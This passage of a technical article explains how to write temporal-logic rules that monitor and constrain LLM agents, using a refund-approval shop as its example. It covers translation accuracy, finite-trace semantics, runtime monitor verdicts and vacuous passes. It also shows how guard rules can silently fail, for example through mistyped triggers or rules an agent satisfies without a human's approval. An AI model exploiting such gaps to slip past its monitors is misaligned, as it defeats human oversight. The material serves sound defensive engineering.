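The email rule, "email_requires_review", fits its form better, since a review naturally follows a draft. But the rule doesn't mention sending, so an agent that drafts an email, sends it and stops would satisfy it. Xavier and colleagues report that their graph search found a workflow with no review after a draft. Under the automaton printed in the paper, that workflow violates the rule only if the agent can draft twice without a review in between, so either the workflow contains such a path or the program is stricter than the printed automaton. Another of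 their policies requires an agent to anonymize personal data within three steps of fetching it, which is a proper use of a response rule.

Agentproof can express precedence in another way, with an optional check that every path to a listed sensitive tool passes through a human step. The check deletes all human steps from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path bypasses human review. With "deploy" on the list, this check would catch the unapproved deployment that the temporal rule accepts. However, it only establishes that a person was involved, not that the person approved. For LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name. The paper's finding that 10 of the 18 workflows lacked a human gate comes from a simpler check, which looks for a human step anywhere in the graph.

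With some effort, the rule language could also express precedence at runtime. A developer could tag every event except a deployment as "harmless" and write "harmless U approve". The automaton enters "violated" if a deployment comes before the first approval, and it accepts a run in which neither occurs.

Xavier and colleagues wrote the 15 policies as illustrations, and nobody was relying on them to protect a real system. They acknowledge that because they designed both the policies and the language, they were unlikely to think of requirements the language couldn't express. They list past operators as future work and conclude that none of the 15 policies needs one, but the deployment rule is a reason to doubt that.

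### How accurate are language models?

Language models now mostly produce valid formulas, but a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. The rules Claude wrote for Agent-C were valid, for example, but one did not check whose profile the agent was reading. Researchers usually judge meaning by testing whether a formula is logically equivalent to a correct one, as Greenman and colleagues did. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) applies this test to 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Each formula is paired with one literal sentence and three paraphrases written by language models.

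Two other studies report separately whether formulas are valid and whether they have the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system that restricts the model to grammatical output and repairs errors, and compares the system with general-purpose models. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds symbolic checks to small open models.

| Study | System | Well-formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
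| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o with five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The study's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with the full set of checks | 92.8% | 38.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. The gap between how often formulas are well-formed and how often they have the right meaning is more informative. With the full set of checks, Mistral-7B's well-formed output rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but more than half of its formulas still had the wrong meaning.

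Simple automatic checks miss many wrong formulas. The *NeuroNL2LTL* study also tested whether each formula was satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace obeys it, and non-trivial. 86.2% of the system's outputs were well-formed and passed both tests, but only 27.8% of all outputs had the correct meaning. At least 58% of the outputs were therefore wrong formulas that passed every check.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the sentence being translated. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) had six language models translate each of 15 requirements five times. About 75% of the translations were correct. Every translation was correct for two of the requirements, but only 17% were correct for the hardest. Four of the six models failed all five times on that requirement, so sampling those models again and picking the most common answer would not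 have helped.

Results vary between studies partly because the tasks differ. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) separates the structure of a formula from its propositions. In one test, placeholders replace the facts in the sentence and the system only has to arrange them correctly, which existing systems do very well. Performance was notably lower in another test, where a model has to work out which fact in the world each placeholder stands for. For the shop, the first task is to turn "no a without an earlier b" into G(a → O b), and the second is to realize that b must be a staff member's approval on that order. The second task depends on knowledge of the tools and logs, which the English policy may not mention.

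The agent-safety literature also contains a lower figure, but it comes from a different task than writing rules about the order of events. Dantas and colleagues argue that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe, citing a finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations by language models have the correct meaning. They state that this range is for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists objects, a starting state and a goal, and a planning program then looks for actions that reach the goal.

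The lower number comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of planning problems such as stacking blocks. Given no examples, GPT-4o wrote files that were readable in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but that described the intended problem in only 24.8%. In roughly 70% of cases, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues give 34.2% for the best model with extra training on the task. *Planetarium* supports the point that well-formed output can have the wrong meaning, but its percentages don't apply to temporal logic.

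### Catching a bad translation

An engineer can translate a formula back into English and compare the result with the original policy. This check relies partly on reading formulas, which people in Greenman and colleagues' study did more accurately than writing them. It works only if the English is more explicit than the original policy. If a model translates G(refund → F approve) as "every refund has an approval", the translation hides the mistake, whereas "after every refund, an approval must follow" exposes it. Using a fixed template for each operator is safer than asking the model that wrote the formula to translate it, because the model may repeat its misreading.

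Example traces avoid the wording problem. An employee who knows no logic can say whether the shop should allow ⟨refund, approve⟩, and a program can check that answer against the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some of their participants would have avoided errors if the questions had asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

Anand and colleagues automate this comparison using labels from a language model instead of a person. When a formula and a label conflict, the model that translated the manual can revise the formula or challenge the label by citing the manual, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. If the translating and labeling models both misread "refunds require approval" as a response property, the formulas and labels will match and the program will report nothing. A person's labels would be more independent of the translating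 model.

A third option is for the translator to stop when its confidence is low. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for instructions to robots. It builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time, prompting a language model several times for each and using the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. It then selects which answers to keep using conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies here on examples with known translations, so that the correct answer is among those kept with a probability the user chooses.

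If one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it asks a second model the same question and keeps the answers that both models support. If several still remain, a person chooses, and if none is right, the translation stops. If such a system were extended to past operators and its answers after "G(refund →" were split between O approve and F approve, it would consult the second model and, if necessary, a person. A standard translator would pick the more frequent answer.

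Under the method's assumptions, the finished formula matches the instruction with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets α. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99% with user intervention as low as 0.378%. In one comparison, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The guarantee is an average over instructions drawn from the same source as the calibration examples. It doesn't ensure that a particular rule is correct, and a shop's refund policy may look nothing like "pick up the red box and place it in storage". Sundarsingh and colleagues also report strong results on some unfamiliar instructions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The method also relies on the person to choose correctly when the models disagree. That choice may be between U and W, which half of the students in Greenman and colleagues' second round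 couldn't reliably tell apart.

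## What does a property require when a run ends?

Pnueli's LTL describes runs that go on forever, which suits an operating system or a network protocol. But an agent's run ends when the customer leaves, the agent finishes the task or the program reaches its step limit. An engineer therefore has to know what a formula requires at the last step, which has no step after it.

One convention turns a finished run into an endless one by repeating its last state forever. Alpern and Schneider did this, and Bauer and Haslum describe it in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* as a common approach in automated planning. It makes sense for lasting states, such as the position of a stopped robot, but works badly for events. In the shop, ⟨approve, refund⟩ would become an approval followed by endless refunds, which violates the limit of one refund.

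### LTL on finite traces

De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, use a version of the logic called LTLf, which evaluates formulas only on the steps in the run. The operators keep their usual meanings, except that there are no steps after the last one, n. The event required by F or U must therefore occur by step n, G covers only the steps up to n, and X p is true at step i exactly when i < n and p is true at step i + 1.

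Under these definitions, a run that ends after ⟨approve, refund⟩ violates the response rule G(refund → F send_message), because no message follows the refund.

Other formulas change meaning when a run ends. On an endless run, G F send_message requires infinitely many messages. On a finite run, it requires only that the last event be a message, because F send_message can be true at the last step only if that step is a message, and a message there also makes F send_message true at every earlier step. F G send_message requires, on an endless run, that every event from some point on be a message, but on a finite run it means the same as G F send_message. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting "always" and "eventually" isn't meaningful on finite traces. Response rules keep a useful meaning because an implication separates the two operators.

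LTLf also requires a trace to have at least one step. If the log records only tool calls, a session in which the agent only talks leaves an empty trace. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes an alternative logic in which every formula is true of the empty trace under the weak view and false under the strong view. A checker that accepts empty traces has to adopt some such convention, and its users may not know which.

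### Strong next and weak next

At the last step, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. X is called strong next. Weak next, written N here, makes N p true at the last step whatever p is, and it agrees with X at every other step. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines N p as ¬X¬p. The two operators are equivalent on endless runs, so an engineer who learned standard LTL may never have had to choose between them.

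The right choice depends on whether the rule demands that something follow or forbids it. Take "exactly one refund", which in standard LTL is

F refund ∧ G(refund → X G ¬refund)

The run ⟨approve, refund⟩ contains exactly one refund, but under LTLf it violates the formula because X requires a step after the refund. Replacing X with N fixes this. In G(refund → X send_message), the same replacement would be a mistake because the formula would then allow an agent to issue a refund and stop without sending the message.

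### A rule for verifying tool outputs

The survey by Dantas and colleagues gives the formula G(tool_call → X verify_output) as a rule requiring verification immediately after each tool call. The survey uses LTLf to evaluate plans, so X is the strong next operator.

Suppose first that the system doesn't log verification as a tool call. If the last step of a run is a call, the run violates the rule under strong next and satisfies it under weak next. Strong next is better here because weak next would allow the last call, which might be a refund, to go unverified.

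Now suppose verification is itself a tool call, so tool_call is true whenever verify_output is. Suppose also that a finite run of n steps has a tool call at step i and satisfies the formula under strong next.

1. Because tool_call is true at step i, there must be a step i + 1, and verify_output must be true there.
2. Verification is a tool call, so tool_call is also true at step i + 1.
3. The same reasoning applies to step i + 1, then to step i + 2, and so on up to step n.
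4. At step n, tool_call is true, so the formula requires a step n + 1, which doesn't exist.

This is a contradiction, so only runs with no tool calls satisfy the rule. Weak next removes step 4 but not the chain before it. Every step after the first tool call must still be a verification, so the agent can make only one useful call per run.

| Run | Verification isn't a tool call, X | Verification isn't a tool call, N | Verification is a tool call, X | Verification is a tool call, N |
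|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨read_order⟩ | violates | satisfies | violates | satisfies |
| ⟨read_order, verify_output⟩ | satisfies | satisfies | violates | satisfies |
| ⟨read_order, verify_output, read_order⟩ | violates | satisfies | violates | violates |
| ⟨read_order, verify_output, read_order, verify_output⟩ | satisfies | satisfies | violates | violates |

The repair is to exempt verification from the calls that need verifying:

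G((tool_call ∧ ¬verify_output) → X verify_output)

With strong next, this formula gives the results in the table's first column of verdicts, however the system logs verification.

The survey uses the original formula only to illustrate the notation. But it defines a plan as a sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools. If tool_call is true of each action and the trace has one step per action, the last step is always a tool call, so every plan violates the formula.

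### How people handle the end of a trace

People who know temporal logic miss this kind of fault. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, followed up the 2022 study of LTL errors with five more surveys, which collected over 3,000 responses in three years. Three tested LTLf. Two of these went to students on a course about self-programming agents at a British university (22 in 2023 and 18 in 2024), after lectures on both LTL and LTLf. The third went to 24 people at or around a research symposium on finite-trace logics for AI, 11 of whom described themselves as knowledgeable about LTLf.

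| Wrong answers | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 | Researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why a trace violates a formula | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Formula to English | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| English to formula | 21% | 25% | 34% |
| Judge whether an LTL equation holds in LTLf | 7% | 7% | 21% |

These figures don't show that researchers understand LTLf less well than students. Most of the researchers had not had a recent lecture on the subject, and each had 15 minutes at the symposium to answer a random subset of the questions. The first row also partly reflects the question format. In 2023 the explanation questions were multiple choice, and more than one option could reasonably apply. The students' error rate fell once the 2024 version asked for free text.

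In the other two surveys, students in an American embedded-systems course answered questions about standard LTL. The 31 students surveyed before any lecture on LTL got 66% of the writing questions wrong. The 24 surveyed after a lecture got 63% wrong, though their questions were harder.

In the three LTLf surveys, the most common error that Greenman and colleagues could classify was requiring too many or too few steps (31 cases). One question asked participants to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) for a panel of colored lights. The formula requires every red light to be followed by another two steps later, so no finite trace with a red light satisfies it, for the same reason that the verification rule rejects every tool call. Seven answers missed this, one of them from the symposium. Nine other answers required too few steps. They were meant to specify a light that is on, then off, and then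 keeps alternating, but they used weak next throughout and so accepted a trace with a single step.

Six students made the reverse mistake of treating an infinite trace as if it ended. When asked to write "Green is on in the final state" in standard LTL, they wrote F G green. That formula is correct in LTLf, but the right answer was that standard LTL can't express the statement, because an infinite trace has no final state.

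### Verdicts while the run continues

A runtime monitor also has no information about when the run will end. However long a run has gone without an approval, the next event could be one, so the monitor can return "false" for F approve only after the run ends.

The three verdicts that Leucker and Schallhart recommend come from *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, which they wrote with Andreas Bauer. A property is monitorable after a given beginning of a run if some continuation would lead to the verdict "true" or "false".

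By this definition, F approve is monitorable, because an approval makes it permanently true, but G(refund → F send_message) is not. The monitor can never return "false" for the second formula, because a later message can always satisfy it for all earlier refunds, and can never return "true", because another refund can always follow. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) notes that a wide range of formulas are also not monitorable.

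Bauer and colleagues therefore split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the run would satisfy the property if it stopped now. The table shows the verdicts on a growing trace for the response rule and for a version that requires the message within two steps of the refund.

| Step | Event | Three verdicts | Four verdicts | Four verdicts, two-step deadline |
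|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | inconclusive | presumably true | presumably true |
| 2 | refund | inconclusive | presumably false | presumably false |
| 3 | read_order | inconclusive | presumably false | presumably false |
| 4 | read_order | inconclusive | presumably false | false |
| 5 | send_message | inconclusive | presumably true | false |

The four verdicts show when a message is outstanding, but "presumably false" does not justify blocking a call, because every refund produces it until the message is sent. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' framework, uses these four verdicts internally and blocks an action only if it causes a permanent violation. A response rule stays "active" while the response is outstanding and becomes "fail" if the session ends without it, so "active" in a log does not mean the rule passed. Xiao and colleagues prove that the verdicts during and after a run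 agree for safety properties, as long as the rule's assumptions about the environment hold. They do not claim this for response rules, where the failure may appear only after the money has been sent.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against any use of finite-trace semantics in monitoring, because a monitor sees only a finite beginning of a behavior that continues and shouldn't treat it as a finished run. The argument fits an agent that watches an inbox indefinitely better than it fits a customer-service session, which does end.

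The choice affects which calls a guard blocks. Suppose a guard enforces the faulty verification rule in a system that logs verification as a tool call. If the guard evaluates the rule over endless continuations, it allows the first call, because the agent could keep verifying forever, and then blocks everything except verification. If it uses finite continuations, it blocks the first call, because no finished run containing that call can satisfy the rule. An engineer would notice either failure, but the second happens before the agent has done anything.

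### Deadlines and past-time rules

With the two-step deadline, the violation becomes definite at step 4, and the message at step 5 comes too late. A guard can act on this by rejecting any action at step 4 other than a message, but it can't prevent every violation. In the shop, people's events count as steps, so a staff member who opens a review at step 4 would use up the agent's last chance to comply. Agentproof's response form has a different kind of deadline, in which b must come before a recurs.

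A deadline alone doesn't determine whether a run that ends early violates the rule. Suppose the customer leaves and the run ends one step after the refund, before the agent sends a message. The run violates the rule if it is written with strong next, as G(refund → X(send_message ∨ X send_message)), where ∨ means "or". If weak next (N) replaces both X's, the run satisfies the rule because it ended before the deadline.

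Past-time rules require no waiting. When the agent proposes a refund, the trace already determines whether O approve is true, so the check for G(refund → O approve) returns yes or no immediately. The end of the run doesn't change the result, because no obligation is outstanding. Xiao and colleagues describe another agent guardrail, FORGE, whose policies can require a past condition but not a follow-up action, so its checks return only "permit" or "deny".

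A past-time formula can still express a follow-up if the monitor evaluates it at the last step. The formula

¬(¬send_message S refund)

is true if no refund is still waiting for a message. Evaluated at the last step, it accepts exactly the finished runs that satisfy G(refund → F send_message). This isn't peculiar to response rules. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) reports that past-only LTL can express the same properties of finite traces as LTLf. Translating between the two is expensive, however, so engineers do better to write the past-time version directly.

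If the shop also records an event end_session whenever the agent closes a conversation, the follow-up becomes an enforceable safety property:

G(end_session → ¬(¬send_message S refund))

A guard can now keep the session open while a customer is owed a message, as Anand and colleagues' guard does for an outstanding booking. But if the program crashes right after the refund, the trace contains no end_session, so it satisfies this rule. Checking the original response rule against the finished log would catch that run.

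## How can a property pass without testing anything?

A rule of the form "if … then" holds on any run in which the "if" part never becomes true. The crashed session satisfied the end_session rule this way, because it never reached an end_session event. A small slip can have the same effect on every run. Suppose the shop's engineer writes the refund policy as

G(issue_refund → O approve)

but the agent's framework lists the tool as refund. No step ever makes issue_refund true, so every trace satisfies the formula, including ⟨refund⟩. A model checker reports that the property holds, and a runtime monitor never blocks a refund. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the name for this fault, "antecedent failure", to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant. The antecedent is the "if" part of the rule, also called its trigger.

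In an agent system, a rule's trigger can fail to match for several reasons. A developer may rename a tool and leave the old name in the rules. Some refunds may go through a payment channel that the agent's log doesn't record. The trigger may also be in a workflow branch that never runs, for instance because the branch waits for verify_identity to return "ok" when the tool returns "OK". A hand-written check that a task is complete can pass without testing anything for the same reasons.

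The "then" part can also be always true. Suppose the engineer defines approve as "the log entry has an approval field", and the logging program writes that field on every entry, even if it's blank. Refunds now trigger the rule, but O approve is true at every step, so no refund can violate the rule.

A wrong name for the trigger produces no errors, so it is harder to notice than a wrong name for `approve`, which would make the monitor block every refund and soon lead customers to complain.

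### Testing whether a pass was vacuous

Hardware engineers encountered this problem long before anyone wrote rules for language-model agents. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They wrote that "vacuous passes always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure comes from one laboratory's experience with hardware, so it isn't an estimate for agent rules.

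*Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) reports that most engineers at the time looked for such passes with extra hand-written checks. For the shop, such a check might search the model for any run that contains issue_refund. It would catch the wrong tool name but miss the approval field that is always present, because the trigger does occur in that case.

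Beer and colleagues therefore defined vacuity for every part of a formula. A formula passes vacuously in a model if it holds there and has a part that could be replaced with any other formula without making it fail. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe a vacuous property more simply as one that holds and could be made stricter without failing.

There are infinitely many possible replacements, so nobody can try them all. Kupferman and Vardi showed that trying one is enough for each occurrence of a part, and their method covers LTL, which Beer and colleagues' method did not. The right replacement depends on the occurrence's polarity, which is positive if the occurrence lies under an even number of negations and negative otherwise. Because "p → q" is short for "¬p ∨ q", the "if" part of a rule lies under one more negation than the "then" part.

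If a positive occurrence is true at fewer steps, the formula can only become harder to satisfy, so false is the hardest replacement. For a negative occurrence, the hardest replacement is true. A formula that survives the hardest replacement survives all the others too. The whole check runs as follows:

1. Confirm that the formula holds in the model.
2. Choose one occurrence of an atomic proposition and find its polarity.
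3. Replace the occurrence with false if it is positive, or with true if it is negative.
4. Check the changed formula against the same model.
5. If the changed formula holds, the occurrence had no effect and the pass was vacuous. If it fails, keep the counterexample.
6. Repeat for each remaining occurrence.

The counterexample from step 5 is called an interesting witness. It satisfies the original formula but violates the changed one, so the replaced part affected the result on that run.

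In the rule with the wrong tool name, G(issue_refund → O approve), the proposition approve is positive, so the check replaces it with false. O false is false at every step, so the formula becomes G ¬issue_refund. This holds because no tool has that name, so the original pass was vacuous. The check reports approve as the part without effect, although the mistake is in issue_refund, because the rule never triggers and its result can't depend on approvals.

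Now suppose the engineer corrects the name and checks G(refund → O approve) against a workflow in which staff approve each refund first. Replacing approve with false gives G ¬refund. The workflow violates this formula, so the model checker returns the run ⟨verify_identity, read_order, approve, refund⟩. The run satisfies the original rule only because of the approval, so it is an interesting witness. The engineer can show it to the shop's staff as an example of what the rule permits.

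The trigger needs its own check. Because refund has negative polarity, the check replaces it with true. The formula becomes G O approve, which requires an approval at the first step of every run. In a normal workflow, this formula fails on a run that begins with verify_identity. If the approve label is faulty and counts every log entry as an approval, the formula holds, which reveals the error.

| Situation | Original rule | approve replaced with false | Trigger replaced with true |
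|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger never occurs | holds | holds | fails |
| approve is true at every step | holds | fails | holds |
| Rule and workflow both work | holds | fails | fails |

Each replacement requires one more model-checking run, with a formula no longer than the original. Run time grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. Agent rules tend to be short, so the size of the model usually affects run time more. Testing the individual propositions is enough, without also testing larger parts of the formula. Replacing a larger part makes the formula at least as strict as replacing a proposition inside it, so if the formula still passes with the larger part replaced, it also passes with only the proposition replaced. The shop's rule therefore needs only two extra runs.

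### When the same fact appears more than once

The check above handles one occurrence at a time. An engineer might also want to know whether a fact matters to a rule at all, but Beer and colleagues' definition does not work well for this.

Suppose flagged is true while the shop suspects a customer of fraud, and a rule requires that a flagged customer stay flagged:

G(flagged → X flagged)

In G(flagged → X flagged), the first flagged has negative polarity and the second has positive polarity, so no single replacement is the hardest to satisfy for both occurrences. Replacing both with true gives G(true → X true), and replacing both with false gives G(false → X false). Both formulas hold on every infinite run. By this test the rule would be vacuous in every model, even though it requires flagged to stay true once it becomes true.

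Trying every possible formula as a replacement gives a better but unstable answer. In a model where the customer is flagged at every step and the run never ends, all the steps look alike, so any formula built from `flagged` and future operators is true at every step or at none. The rule still holds whichever formula replaces `flagged`, so the pass counts as vacuous.

If the model also includes an unrelated fact, night, which alternates between true and false, replacing flagged with night gives G(night → X night), which fails. The pass is then no longer vacuous, even though the rule and the customer's status have not changed.

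Allowing past operators in the replacement has the same effect. The formula ¬Y true is true only at the first step, which has no previous step. Replacing flagged with this formula makes the rule fail even in the original model. Armoni and colleagues used such examples to argue that a verdict of vacuity shouldn't depend on unrelated facts or on which operators the language includes.

Trace vacuity tests whether part of a formula matters by replacing that part with a new variable x, which may be true or false at each step independently of everything else. The part has no effect only if the formula holds for every choice of x. For example, replacing flagged in G(flagged → X flagged) gives G(x → X x). This fails when x is true at step 1 and false at step 2, so flagged does affect the rule.

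| What may replace flagged | Customer always flagged | Same model with night added |
|---|---|---|
| Only true or false | vacuous | vacuous |
| Any formula with future operators | vacuous | not vacuous |
| Any formula with past and future operators | not vacuous | not vacuous |
| A variable with any value at each step | not vacuous | not vacuous |

Checking for trace vacuity also takes little computation. The model checker adds one unconstrained variable to the model and then checks the changed formula as usual.

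Armoni and colleagues recommend checking single occurrences as well as whole facts, because each check finds faults that the other misses. In the model where the customer is always flagged, the single-occurrence check replaces the first `flagged` with `true`. The result, `G X flagged`, holds, so the "if" part has no effect, and the engineer learns that the model contains no unflagged customers.

The opposite case arises when a rule treats two groups alike. Suppose gold is true of customers in the shop's loyalty program, and the engineer writes

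(gold ∧ G(refund → O approve)) ∨ (¬gold ∧ G(refund → O approve))

Loyalty status makes no difference to this rule, but replacing the first `gold` with false makes the formula fail for loyalty members, and replacing the second with true makes it fail for everyone else. Only a check that replaces both occurrences at once detects that `gold` is irrelevant.

Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity is also unstable for rules written in a branching-time logic, which can describe the choices open at each point as well as single runs. Their example is the rule that, at every state, a fact p has the same value in all possible next states. In a model with one state, p counts as having no effect. If that state is split into two copies that behave identically, p counts as having an effect, even though no ordinary formula of the logic can distinguish the two models.

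Under an alternative definition, bisimulation vacuity, a part of a property counts as irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in every model with the same behavior. For LTL, this gives the same answers as trace vacuity, so the simpler trace vacuity check is enough for the rules discussed here.

### Rules that are empty in every system

Some specifications are vacuous whatever system they apply to. Suppose the shop suspends refunds while it investigates a payment problem, and the engineer adds a ban to the existing rule:

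G(refund → O approve) ∧ G ¬refund

Because G ¬refund bans all refunds, the approval rule adds no further restriction. Replacing approve with false turns the approval rule into G ¬refund as well, and the two rules together still accept exactly the same traces.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, considers two definitions of an inherently vacuous specification. Under the first, one of the specification's parts can be replaced with an unconstrained variable without changing the specification's meaning. Under the second, every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously.

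The two definitions agree. A specification is vacuous in every system that satisfies it exactly when at least one of its parts is irrelevant in all of those systems. If each part instead matters in at least one of them, those systems can be merged into one that can behave like any of them. The merged system still satisfies the specification, and every part matters in it, so the specification isn't vacuous in that system.

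A program tests part of a specification by searching for a trace that satisfies the original specification but violates the version with that part changed. If no such trace exists, the part has no effect. The search is a satisfiability check, so testing for inherent vacuity is about as hard as checking whether any trace can satisfy the specification, though it finds more problems.

| Rules | Fault | Simplest check that finds it |
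|---|---|---|
| F refund ∧ G ¬refund | No trace satisfies both rules | Satisfiability |
| G(flagged → (flagged U flagged)) | Every trace satisfies the rule | Tautology |
| G(refund → O approve) ∧ G ¬refund | The first rule adds nothing | Redundancy |
| G((refund ∧ gold) → O approve) ∧ G((refund ∧ ¬gold) → O approve) | gold has no effect | Inherent vacuity |

The second row adapts an example from Fisman and colleagues, in which a beginner tries to write "once raised, an error signal stays raised". The formula p U p is true at any step where p is true, so the rule requires nothing of later steps.

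The refund ban in the third row passes the first two checks, since ⟨read_order⟩ satisfies the pair of rules and ⟨refund⟩ violates it. A redundancy check deletes one rule at a time and tests whether this changes the meaning of the set. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block's specification in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. In the fourth row, however, neither rule can be deleted, because each covers customers that the other doesn't. The engineer needs the vacuity check to discover that one rule that doesn't mention gold could replace both.

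People with training in logic also write rules that every run satisfies. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed users with a working knowledge of temporal logic. One task was to formalize the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant instead wrote that at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds.

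No vehicle can violate this formula. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication is true. If the speed is above 100 for the full 30 seconds, it is also above 100 for the first 20. The participant needed "and" instead of "if … then". The shop's engineer would make a similar mistake by writing F(refund → O approve), which is true of any run with a step that isn't a refund.

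Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that checks timed specifications for tautologies, contradictions, redundancy and vacuity before there is any system to test. They warn that such checks can miss faults if the program treats related propositions as independent, for instance by ignoring that a speed above 100 is always above 80.

Agent rules have the same weakness. G(open_review → ¬store_credit) is the store-credit ban with its inner G missing. A checker can prove that no run violates it only if someone specifies that one event occurs per step. Similarly, a checker can find that verify_output has no effect in G(tool_call → X verify_output) on finite runs only if someone specifies that verification is a tool call.

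### Vacuity when other people control some events

An agent's run also depends on customers and staff, whose actions the agent can't control. Fisman and colleagues extend inherent vacuity to this setting by treating two specifications as equivalent if the same systems can guarantee them whatever the environment does. The extended check could expose a dangerous kind of mistake in permission rules.

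An engineer might write the response rule G(refund → F approve) instead of requiring approval first. If the checker is set up as if the agent controls approvals, the rule isn't vacuous, because the agent can issue a refund and then approve it. In the shop, however, staff control approvals and may withhold them. An agent that has issued a refund can't guarantee that an approval will follow, so only an agent that never issues refunds can guarantee that the rule holds.

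In this setting, the response rule is equivalent to G ¬refund, which forbids every refund, even an approved one. The correct rule, G(refund → O approve), requires an approval before any refund. It passes the same check, since an agent can wait for an approval and then issue the refund.

A simpler check for realizability wouldn't reveal the mistake. A rule is realizable if some agent can satisfy it whatever the environment does, and an agent that never issues refunds satisfies the response rule. The stronger vacuity check is in the same complexity class as realizability, and its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This makes it impractical for long specifications but is less of a problem for a rule with two propositions.

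Checking the formula alone cannot reveal a wrong tool name. Without information about the shop's tools, a program cannot determine whether G(issue_refund → O approve) or G(refund → O approve) uses the correct name.

### Rules that are meant to stay silent

A rule that never triggers may be what its owner wants. Suppose the agent has a tool called delete_account, but the workflow never uses it. The rule G(delete_account → O approve) passes vacuously, and the shop's owner is pleased that the agent deletes no accounts.

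In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that verifiers in published studies didn't regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require checks that take a lot of computation. A user may therefore wait a long time for results that don't interest her.

This conflicts with the IBM team's claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. The difference may be partly due to timing, because the IBM claim concerns the first verification runs of new designs, when one would expect many faults. The definitions also differ in how many passes they count as vacuous. Purandare and Somenzi's more cautious claim, that vacuous properties often signal problems, fits the evidence better.

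Fisman and colleagues also accept that an engineer may have good reasons to keep a vacuous specification, for instance because later versions will treat its cases differently. Deleting the shop's approval rule while refunds are suspended would be a mistake, because the shop will need it again when refunds resume.

The best response to a vacuous pass is to ask the rule's owner what they intended. If the owner confirms that the agent should never delete an account, the engineer can add G ¬delete_account and keep the approval rule as a backup. If a later workflow change makes deletion possible, the new rule will fail and the engineer will find out.

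However, the vacuity check does not catch a wrong tool name in a plain ban. If the engineer writes G ¬issue_refund when the tool's name is refund, the rule holds on every run, including runs with refunds. The proposition is negated, so the check replaces it with true and gets G ¬true, which fails on every run. The check therefore reports that the pass was not vacuous, just as it does for a correctly named ban that the agent obeys.

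The engineer can distinguish the two by checking every tool name in the rules against the framework's list of tools. Old logs are less reliable because a forbidden tool may never have appeared in one.

### Quiet runs, quiet test suites and unreachable triggers

If a customer only asks about a delivery, the run might be ⟨read_order, send_message⟩. This run satisfies the refund rule without testing it, which is normal. Dokhanchi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such runs among test results, so that a developer doesn't count them as evidence that the rule works.

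Applying the full vacuity check to single runs would flag too many of them. For example, it would flag the run ⟨approve, refund⟩, which is what the shop wants. Replacing refund with true gives G O approve, and the run satisfies this too because the approval comes first. Judged on this run alone, refund has no effect on the rule. The delivery run shows that refund does have an effect, since that run satisfies the original rule but violates G O approve.

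Fisman and colleagues note that if a system has only one possible run, any pass of "p or q" is vacuous, because whichever of the two is true would have been enough by itself. It makes more sense to pool the runs of a test suite and call a part of the formula irrelevant only if the formula still holds on all of them after that part is changed.

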